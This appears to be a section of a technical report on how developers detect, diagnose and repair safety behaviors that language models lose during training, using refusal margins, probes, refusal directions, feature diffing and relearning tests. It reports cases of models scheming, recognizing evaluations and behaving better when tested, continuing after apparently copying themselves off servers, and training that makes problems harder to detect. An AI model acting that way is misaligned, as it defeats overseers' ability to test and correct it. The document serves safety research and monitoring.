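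This separation weakens each time a developer changes the replay data in response to a test result, because the next model fits that test a little better even if no test prompt ever enters training. Developers can avoid this by keeping a final set of situations that nobody looks at until the release decision, but that set can be used only once. If a behavior has only a dozen known cases, there may not be enough to set some aside.

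## Signals inside the model that precede a visible loss

A behavioral test detects a loss only once the model has begun to fail. The probabilities behind a model's responses can change earlier, and so can its activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing a response. In a few small experiments, these signals changed before the behavior did, sometimes hundreds of training steps before. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens with a rare safety behavior. The evidence comes from ordinary refusals, a refusal built into a toy network, and bad behaviors that training added.

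### Tracking the refusal margin

The simplest early signal is the refusal margin. A developer can compute it from the probabilities a model gives to different openings of its response to a harmful prompt:

m = ln(p_refuse / p_comply)

The refusal margin is ln(p_refuse / p_comply), where p_refuse is the total probability of openings such as "I can't" and p_comply is the total probability of openings such as "Sure, here". If each total covers only one token, the margin equals the difference between the two tokens' raw scores. Suppose p_refuse and p_comply are 0.90 and 0.02 before a training stage and 0.60 and 0.30 after it. The margin has fallen from 3.8 to 0.7, although the most likely response is still a refusal. Measuring the margin requires no sampling, so a developer can do it at every checkpoint.

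For an agent, the developer can save a transcript that stops just before a risky deletion and compare the probability that the model asks the user a question with the probability that it issues the delete command. For refusals, the developer needs to update the list of opening phrases from each checkpoint's own responses. Otherwise a model that has only learned to phrase its refusals differently will appear to be losing them. A reasoning model may also decide whether to ask or delete in its written reasoning, and the gap between the two probabilities at the final action then depends on which reasoning the saved transcript contains.

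### A toy experiment with a fading refusal

An independent researcher tracked the margin in a 2026 experiment posted on the forum LessWrong. The researcher trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on an ordinary skill and a refusal, then on an unrelated task. A monitor regularly checked how far the activations had drifted, how strongly they pointed in a direction associated with refusing, and how the new task's gradients related to those of the old behaviors. It raised an alert when a signal crossed a fixed threshold, and the researcher set this rule before seeing the final results.

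In all three runs, the alert came at step 60. The refusal failed at steps 210, 2,000 and 300, which was 150, 1,940 and 240 steps later. A further test, which put pressure on the context the refusal relied on, gave 100, 1,140 and 200 steps of warning.

The runs were nearly identical, yet the refusal lasted almost ten times as long in one as in another. The margin fell much more regularly, starting at about 10 and halving every 40 to 150 steps. A margin that shrinks this way approaches zero without crossing it, which may explain the erratic timing. With a half-life of 100 steps, it would fall from 10 to about 0.6 in 400 steps, and after that small random changes could decide when the model stops refusing. The margins ended at 1.04, 0.81 and −6.43. Two were still positive after the refusal had failed, so a positive average margin doesn't guarantee that a behavior is safe.

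The monitor gave no warning before the ordinary skill declined. Accuracy on it dropped below 90% between steps 10 and 20, about 40 to 50 steps before the alert. The researcher attributes the difference to how deeply training had installed each behavior. The gradient norm was about 0.0002 for the refusal and 0.06 for the skill, so the refusal weakened more slowly. Real refusals tend to be shallow, and the researcher acknowledges this one may have been an easy case.

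The alerts were also poor predictors of whether or when the refusal would fail. When the later task used a separate vocabulary, the alert went off in all three runs, but the refusal failed in only one during the observation period. The margin had still fallen by about 36%, so the monitor was detecting a real change. A control run without interference raised no alert. In the six runs where the refusal always failed, the alert came at step 60 every time, but the failures ranged from step 160 to step 2,000. A rule to start testing 60 steps into any new task would have worked equally well.

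The researcher lists other limits: the network had a single hand-coded refusal, the smoothness of the margin was noticed only afterwards, and the cost of monitoring a large model this way is unknown.

### Early signs in larger models

Goodfire, an interpretability company, found an early sign of lost refusals in the language model OLMo 2 1B. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates the difference between an earlier and a later checkpoint with the same formula as ALE, where a larger α exaggerates it more.

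Before reinforcement learning, the model refused a certain request in all 50,000 samples. After the full run, it complied about once in 100 samples. After only 5% of the training, the model still never complied in 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified model complied once in 25.

The method extrapolates the margin. If the margin falls from 12 to 11.5, the model still complies only about 0.001% of the time. With α = 20, the strength used here, the amplified margin is 11.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the amplified model complies 18% of the time.

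This result comes from one mild request, for something hurtful to say about a birthday party. Goodfire doesn't report whether amplification also made the model comply with requests that the finished model kept refusing, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The amplified rate also can't be used to estimate how often the real model fails.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, looked for a warning in the weights. They trained a model on harmful answers and used the change in its weights as a danger direction, V. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples and measured how far its weights had moved along that direction:

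distance = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

The distance rose quickly from 0 to about 6 while a safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score fell below 1. Most of the movement came before most of the damage, as in the toy network. Wang and colleagues didn't test an alarm threshold, and the safety score had already begun to fall during the early movement. A developer could build a danger direction for a rarer behavior, such as asking before deleting things, by training a copy of an agent to delete without asking, but nobody has checked whether that direction would give a useful warning.

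### A probe may find knowledge the model no longer acts on

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one, a developer records the activations x at one layer for many harmful and harmless prompts, then fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for the harmful ones. The developer can apply the same probe to later checkpoints or fit a new one for each.

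A probe trained to detect harmful requests from a model's activations measures whether the model distinguishes them from harmless ones, not whether it refuses them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in the activations, and that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changes their internal judgment of harm. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), harmless fine-tuning raised the share of jailbreaks that a version of Qwen 2.5 14B complied with from 5.8% to 50.0%, but blocking the requests flagged by a probe lowered it to 4.2%. The probe was a good filter because it still worked after refusals had weakened, which also means it would have been a poor warning of that weakening.

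Probes can also detect information in a model before that information affects behavior. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) followed models of several sizes through training and found that probes were almost perfect by step 1,000, while the influence of the same representations on behavior rose and fell irregularly. The paper supports using probes as sensors, but a sensor for a lost behavior has to track whether the information affects what the model does.

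Researchers can train a probe on what the model goes on to do, such as whether it asks before deleting something. This requires examples of both outcomes, and failures are scarce while the behavior is intact. Even a probe that recognizes failures accurately may not predict them. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested probes on responses that degenerate into endless loops. On Mistral, the probes detected 99% of the failures but flagged the tokens just before a loop about as often as earlier ones. On Llama and Apertus, they gave warning before more than half of the loops. These warnings came within a single response, and warnings across training checkpoints would need a similar test.

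*ObserverBench* (2026) recommends checking simpler explanations before crediting an internal signal. If the model's output probabilities already contain the information, the margin between them is enough. If a classifier that reads only the prompt does as well as the probe, the activations may add nothing. The second check is especially important when comparing checkpoints, because the prompt text stays the same however much the model changes.

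### What the refusal direction can and cannot show

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts:

r = average x on harmful prompts − average x on harmless prompts

Suppose activations had only two components, with averages of (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0). If the direction at a later checkpoint is (1, 1), the cosine between the two is 0.71, so the direction has turned by 45 degrees. To test whether the direction causes refusals, a researcher can remove it from the activations while the model responds. Removing (2, 0) sets the first component to zero.

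Ruellan and Benavides-Prado computed the direction from 112 prompts of each kind, at one layer per model, after their sequences of code, summaries and science questions. They took the method from Arditi and colleagues, who had found that removing a single direction nearly eliminated refusals in 13 open models. The table gives averages over three task orders:

| Model and training | Cosine with original direction | Attack success | Refusals eliminated by removing the direction |
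|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before fine-tuning | 1.000 | 52.1% | 42% |
| Mistral, no replay | 0.737 | 69.6% | None (refusals rose) |
| Mistral, ER | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Mistral, DER | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% |
| Mistral, DER++ | 0.960 | 7.1% | 30% |
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 1.000 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Llama, no replay | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Llama, ER | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Llama, DER | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |
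| Llama, DER++ | 0.992 | 1.4% | 54% |

A rotated direction shows that training has changed how the model represents these prompts, but not whether safety got better or worse. On Mistral, the direction turned by almost the same angle without replay as with ER, yet one model complied with 70 times as many harmful requests as the other. The direction also got shorter in both cases, so its length was no more informative.

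A model can also be unsafe even when its direction is preserved. DER kept Mistral's direction nearly intact, along with most of its original compliance. Behavior can change too while the direction is preserved. DER++ kept the cosine at 0.960 while attack success fell from 52.1% to 7.1%.

After ER, Llama refused practically every harmful test prompt, but removing its newly computed direction eliminated only 6% of those refusals (last column). Something outside that direction produced the rest, perhaps another direction, another layer or several directions together. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado can't tell which from one layer and 60 test prompts, but the gap between ER and DER recurred with other random seeds and, less strongly, on Gemma. A developer who tracks only the original direction could therefore miss the mechanism behind the current model's refusals.

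Rotation of the refusal direction is also too common to be a good warning sign by itself. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found substantial drift in all three models it followed through instruction tuning, most of it early in training. Comparing runs with similar data can show which ones drift unusually far and deserve a closer look. *RefusalGuard* (2026) separates two changes that a single cosine can miss. Harmful prompts may activate the old direction less strongly, which can be tested by measuring activations along it. Or the set of directions involved in refusing may have changed, which can be tested by recomputing them.

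### Comparing checkpoints feature by feature

Probes and refusal directions are used to test for changes that researchers already have in mind. Model diffing is a broader way to find what training has changed. It often uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers interpret each feature by reading the text that activates it most. A crosscoder learns a shared dictionary for two checkpoints, which can reveal features present in only one. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes caused by narrow fine-tuning.

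Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* used a sparse autoencoder on a full-size commercial model to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model. The comparison covered several sets of prompts, including scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Features for fake or fictional content were among those that increased most on these scenarios, while almost nothing changed on ordinary pretraining documents.

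The final model had misbehaved in none of 100 such scenarios. When Anthropic suppressed features and other internal directions related to recognizing a test, the rate rose to 8% or 9% in the worst cases. Suppressing ten random features produced no misbehavior. The good score therefore seems to have depended partly on the model treating the scenarios as artificial, which could not be seen from the score alone. Even with those directions suppressed, the model misbehaved no more often than Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate was about 11%. The study shows that internal comparisons can reveal a hidden weakness in a large model, but it did not track a safety behavior as it disappeared.

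*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports an internal change in GPT-4o that appeared at a lower share of bad training data than visible misbehavior did. OpenAI researchers picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then artificially strengthened each one and kept the ten that most affected misbehavior. The feature with the largest effect, which they call the toxic persona, became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad. Misbehavior did not appear in their tests until that share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Because the study compares models trained on different mixtures, it doesn't show how many training steps of warning a developer would get. It also concerns a bad behavior appearing rather than a safety behavior disappearing, and the researchers already knew which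 behavior to look for.

Finding the relevant feature is harder when the training is broad. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic took transcripts that stopped just before a harmful or unauthorized action and had both the pretrained and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often than the pretrained model, and took destructive actions somewhat less often. Anthropic struggled to trace these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behavior often changed during training. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data was more informative. A feature may therefore keep its activation level but lose its effect, so a developer would have to test the effect again at each checkpoint by strengthening or suppressing the feature.

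*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model asked to describe differences between models' outputs performed about as well as a method that compares their features using sparse autoencoders. Developers without interpretability tools can therefore start by comparing what two checkpoints write.

### Internal signals still need trigger situations

Margins, probes and feature comparisons only measure how the model processes the inputs it receives, so they don't directly test its response to a harmful system prompt unless an input contains one. Anthropic's comparison on pretraining documents would have missed the changes that appeared in its misconduct scenarios. Google DeepMind's *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* similarly notes that comparing behavior on a fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences, and uses an agent to write new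 prompts to search for them. Tracking the weights doesn't require prompts during monitoring, but defining a danger direction still requires examples of the behavior going wrong.

The trigger situations and harmless twins from behavioral testing can be reused here. For an agent that should ask before deleting, the difference between its average activations on the two sets gives a direction specific to that decision, whereas a direction computed from harmful chat questions may have little to do with that decision.

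Small sets make the direction noisy. Suppose its true length is 3, and activations typically lie a distance of 10 from their group's average. With n situations in each group, the squared error in the direction is about 2 × 10²/n. Two independent estimates from an unchanged model would have an expected cosine of roughly

9 / (9 + 200/n)

This is 0.83 with 112 situations per group and 0.57 with 30. Using the same situations at every checkpoint removes most of this false drift, though the direction may still fit those situations better than new ones.

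A developer also needs to know how large a change in the signal predicts a loss of the behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) creates drift of known strength by fine-tuning models on medical advice and varying the harmful share from none to all. The same approach could calibrate a margin or a probe. The developer would train one copy on data that should not affect the behavior and others on increasing amounts of data that contradicts it, then record how much contradicting data it takes to change the signal and how much it takes to make the behavior fail. At least one copy should also go through a long training stage that omits the trigger situation, because disuse may change the model differently than contradiction does.

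## Deciding what to do when a behavior has weakened

A failed test shows that a model did not produce a behavior on the tested inputs, but not why. The model may never have learned the behavior, may have forgotten it, may have learned a contrary response from later data, or may still have it but not use it on those inputs. Because these causes need different fixes, a developer should hold the release, keep every checkpoint, and find the cause before doing any more training.

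### Finding the cause

Once new prompts have confirmed the drop, the developer should rule out a scoring fault, such as a judge that misses refusals worded in a new way. In Qiu's sequence of training stages, the score on one logic benchmark fell from 46.7 to 35.6 after the math stage. The scoring program reads only a line containing "answer:", and the model had begun to box its answers, as math problems usually require. On another logic benchmark, which reads boxed answers, the same switch accounted for most of an apparent nine-point gain.

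Next, the developer should check each stage's data records and count the examples of the trigger situation that the run actually used, because the plan may list a dataset that never reached the model. The records may also contain examples that reward the wrong response. Only 164 such examples were enough to make the dispatcher models stop following their charter. Leading developers make training mistakes too. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses runs that unintentionally put pressure on models' written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT), which makes that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

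Testing the checkpoints from before and after each stage shows which stage the behavior disappeared in. If that stage has seven saved checkpoints between its start and end, the developer can test the middle one and then halve the remaining interval twice, which locates the loss within an eighth of the stage. This shortcut is reliable only if a lost behavior stays lost, but some skills partly return. Without replay, the score of Qiu's model on its logic, math and code benchmarks fell from 49.1 to 39.5 during the safety stage, then rose to 45.5 during the next one.

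The developer should also vary how the trigger situation appears, for example by stating outright that the data has no backup, or by removing saved notes about the user's preferences. If the model then behaves safely, it still has the behavior but needs an obvious cue. Running the same variations on an earlier checkpoint shows whether later training narrowed the behavior or it was always that narrow.

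| What the checks show | Probable cause | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Every checkpoint fails, and no stage taught the behavior in this situation | Never learned | Write examples and teach it |
| An earlier checkpoint passes, and later data omits the situation | Forgotten | Distillation or replay |
| An earlier checkpoint passes, and later data rewards the wrong response | Overridden | Correct the data and repeat the stage |
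| The model passes when the situation is obvious | Not activated | Change the input, and train on less obvious versions |

### What quick relearning proves

The remaining check is a relearning test, which counts how many examples it takes to restore the behavior. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 on ten examples that made it describe itself as completely obedient. Its safety score on harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals written by the original model then raised the score to about 99%. They call a drop in performance spurious forgetting when the underlying knowledge survives.

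Refusals also return quickly after harmless fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues needed ten safety examples to bring attack success back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 after training on 5,000. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, used a single refusal, repeated for ten passes, to repair models fine-tuned to write database queries:

| Model | Attack success at first | After fine-tuning | After training on one refusal |
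|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 27.0% | 9.7% |

All three models ended with lower attack success than they started with. The single example must have added new caution, so the return of an old behavior can't fully explain the result.

A relearning test needs a control because fast relearning may only mean that the behavior is easy to learn. Two of Li and colleagues' models learned new refusals tied to a marker with only 10 to 20 examples.

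Zheng and colleagues ran a good test of whether a model had lost what it learned, in a separate experiment with invented biographies. A small model learned to answer questions about 100,000 fictional people and then trained on 20,000 new ones. Its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. At each checkpoint, the researchers retrained a copy on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The copy made after 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the one made at the end of the stage scored 96%. Retraining on one half of the people could not have taught the copies about the other half, so the model must have kept the facts.

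Safety behaviors don't divide up so neatly, because examples of asking before some deletions also teach a model to ask before others. The control has to be a model that went through the same stages without the examples of that behavior. If the weakened model needs n_w examples to reach a given standard and the control needs n₀, the share saved is

savings = 1 − n_w / n₀

If the weakened model needs 10 examples to relearn the behavior to a set standard, and a model that never learned it needs 80, the savings are 0.88 (1 − 10/80), which is good evidence that something survived. If both models need 10, the test can't be used to tell whether anything survived. The standard should cover new situations and harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, since ten examples of refusal can also teach a model to refuse nearly everything.

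High savings mean that restoring the behavior will probably take little retraining, but they don't make the model safe. The agent will keep deleting data without asking until somebody retrains it. The word "spurious" is misleading for a safety behavior, because Zheng and colleagues describe a model that has lost the ability to apply what it knows, and a safety behavior only prevents harm when the model applies it.

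Savings at one checkpoint also don't show how the behavior will change with further training. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that models forget facts through two processes. New training first pushes the internal representations of all the old facts in a common direction, which hides the facts. Smaller changes specific to each fact build up more slowly and permanently erode that fact.

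In one study, fine-tuning OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people made its recall of old facts collapse. Recall partly recovered without any replay, then eroded. With facts about real products, recall never recovered during training, yet removing a single direction from each weight update brought most of it back. Waiting for a behavior to return is therefore a poor plan. If the same holds for safety behaviors, which the study didn't test, a developer could repeat the relearning test at several checkpoints. A rise in the number of examples needed to relearn the behavior would suggest that it is eroding and should be repaired soon.

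### The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives a real example of diagnosing a rarely used safety behavior. Early versions of Opus 4 often obeyed harmful system prompts. One version, told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, looked for sellers of weapons-grade nuclear material. Early versions also complied almost every time a system prompt set them up to help sell sham medical products. The same model normally had a strong aversion to such requests, so the problem was not a general lack of refusals.

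While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset but doesn't think the omission was the only cause, and fixing the problem also took several other changes to its alignment training. The system card has no separate result for the restored dataset, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

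After all the changes, compliance in the medical test fell to the much lower level of earlier Claude models. The final Opus 4 very rarely obeyed harmful system prompts, and generally only when the tester also wrote a long opening for the model's response, often on every turn. A related weakness remained, in that the model usually carried on if the context indicated it had already copied itself off Anthropic's servers without permission. Ordinary training had hardly penalized this, and Anthropic added a targeted fix only very late.

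The early versions of Opus 4 had never learned the behavior. Their fine-tuning had included no examples of system prompts that called for a refusal, and what they had learned about refusing users did not carry over well enough. Somebody who compared Opus 4 only with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, might have concluded that training had erased the behavior. Distilling from an earlier checkpoint of Opus 4 would probably have failed, because there was no sign that any checkpoint had the behavior. The data records pointed to the missing examples.

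The case also shows why a developer should rerun the test that exposed a problem. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found so much scheming in an early version that it advised against deploying that version. Anthropic attributed the scheming largely to the system-prompt problem and judged from similar scenarios that the final model was in line with other deployed models. But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version.

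### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | All training since then | Losing newer skills |
| Repeat the stage with replay | A full stage plus the replay steps | Only partial protection |
| Add a short safety stage | A few examples and little computation | Over-refusal and damage to other skills |
| Distill from an earlier model | A short stage and a stored checkpoint | Copying the teacher's faults |

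Returning to an earlier checkpoint makes sense when the later stage added little or its data can't be trusted. Otherwise, recovering one behavior means losing others. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions by searching, with 100 checkpoints saved during training. The final checkpoint solved 2,808 tasks, but at least three checkpoints had solved 4,553. In all five domains studied, the best single checkpoint solved fewer tasks than all the checkpoints combined. These are task skills, but a developer who returns to an earlier checkpoint to recover one safety behavior could lose another in the same way.

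Distillation usually restores a forgotten behavior in fewer steps than repeating the training. Qiu's five stages took 104 steps without replay, and a final distillation stage to recover lost skills added 35. Running the whole sequence with seven replay steps per earlier domain took 174 steps and gave about the same average score. If a developer found the loss at the end, distillation would take 35 more steps, while repeating the training with replay would take 174, or 49 if only the last stage needed repeating. Both methods lowered the score on the newest skill by about a point.

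Replay can also leave part of the loss in place. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, 30% of the model's training data was replay, in the form of chat responses from the original model. This prevented a much larger drop in instruction following, to 45%, but no mixture preserved the skill fully, and the model still needed distillation to recover it. The distillation also raised the model's accuracy on questions about the company's documents from 36% to 41%, so the repair didn't undo the new learning.

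Two other studies of ordinary skills had similar results. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a model's score for extracting answers from text in Indian languages fell from 50.4 to 17.7 during a later round of training, and 20 steps of distillation raised it to 47.1. But its answers were still longer than the teacher's, so the old behavior had not come back exactly. Wang and colleagues restored a search skill to above the teacher's level while largely keeping a shopping skill the model had learned later.

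The student should write the responses used for distillation. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compared this with training on the teacher's responses when transferring safety from one small model to another. Training on the student's own responses worked better, and training on the teacher's could leave the student less safe than ordinary safety training did.

Of the four repairs, a short final safety stage takes the least computing, and only it can teach the model something its training left out without repeating a stage. Zhang and colleagues repaired a Llama 2 model with one refusal example in about a minute of processor time. The side effects need checking, though. Guo and colleagues mostly found little change in general ability after their repairs, but one Llama model lost 10.6 points on a test of yes-or-no reading questions. The safety stage in Qiu's sequence lasted only 21 steps but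 lowered the other benchmarks by almost ten points, though some of that drop may again have been a change in answer format. Mixing ordinary tasks into the safety stage should limit the damage.

If later training data overrode the behavior, the developer should correct the data and repeat that training stage. Patching the finished model leaves the faulty examples in the data, and they will weaken the behavior again in the next run.

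### When the repair fixes only the test

The easiest way to make a model pass a test it has failed is to train it on similar situations, but this can be worse than doing nothing. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on dilemmas like those in their misconduct tests, its results improved on those tests but not in a separate automated audit. The training had made the problem harder to detect without making the model much safer. Redwood Research warns that such training may also teach a model to recognize tests, for instance when the same process generates both the training and test scenarios.

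The person or model that writes the repair examples should therefore not also write the test. As with replay, the repair examples should leave out one kind of situation so that the test can use it. When Anthropic used a few prompts from its automated audits to train Opus 4, it added new audit instructions to test for the same problems in other ways.

The quality of the repair examples matters too. As the last step in making their ethical advice dataset, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution better. Without that step, the misconduct rate after training was 19% instead of about 1%.

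### An invented pipeline, from behavior list to release

In this invented example, a company turns an open model into a coding agent. It first uses supervised fine-tuning on data that includes safety examples, then reinforcement learning on 40,000 coding tasks. The company lists three rare behaviors to protect: asking before an irreversible deletion, refusing a harmful system prompt, and stopping when a supposed simulation turns out to be real. For each behavior, testers write 300 distinct situations that should trigger it, and a similar but harmless version of each one.

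Before training, the company sets its thresholds. The 95% upper bound on each failure rate must be below 3%, which allows three failures in 300 but not four. The agent may ask or refuse needlessly on at most 30 of the 300 twins, and any repair may cost at most two points on the coding benchmark. The first results are:

| Behavior | Failures after supervised fine-tuning | Failures after reinforcement learning | Needless responses after reinforcement learning |
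|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before deletion | 2 | 41 | 12 |
| Refuse harmful system prompt | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Stop at a real system | 96 | 99 | 9 |

Two behaviors fail, for different reasons. One is asking before deletions, which the agent did reliably until reinforcement learning. The training logs contain no deletions that needed permission, so nothing in the data directly rewarded the wrong response. Adding a sentence that says the data has no backup lowers the failures only from 41 to 33, so unclear wording isn't the main cause. Training a copy of the agent on ten examples brings it back within the thresholds, while a control that never had the deletion examples needs 80. The savings are therefore 0.88 (1 − 10/80), and the company concludes that the agent has forgotten the behavior but kept much of what the behavior depends on.

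The agent never learned to stop reliably at a real system. The supervised data contained six examples, all chat questions. Teaching the behavior takes 70 examples for the current model and 80 for a control, a savings of only 0.13. The checkpoint from before reinforcement learning would be a poor teacher for this behavior, though it is a good one for deletions.

The company runs one short repair stage. It distills the deletion behavior from the earlier checkpoint and adds 240 new transcripts about real and simulated systems, half of them harmless twins. It also mixes in harmful system prompts and ordinary coding tasks. The new transcripts cover web servers and databases but leave out public software repositories, and the deletion prompts leave out cloud servers. Another team writes new tests, with 300 situations of the kinds covered in the repair, 300 of a kind left out, and 300 harmless twins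 for each behavior:

| Behavior | Failures, kinds in the repair | Failures, kind left out | Needless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before deletion | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| Refuse harmful system prompt | 2 | 3 | 17 |
| Stop at a real system | 3 | 57 | 26 |

The coding score falls from 61.5% to 60.8%, which is within the limit. The first two behaviors pass. The third passes on web servers and databases but fails 19% of the time on software repositories, so the agent has learned a narrow version of it. Averaging over all 1,800 trigger situations would have given a failure rate of only 3.9%.

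The company decides to release the agent only in a closed environment, without access to the internet or other outside systems, and to require a person to approve any new connection. Before it reconsiders internet access, it will teach the third behavior with a wider range of systems and have the test team write new situations, since the developers have now seen the results on the current ones.
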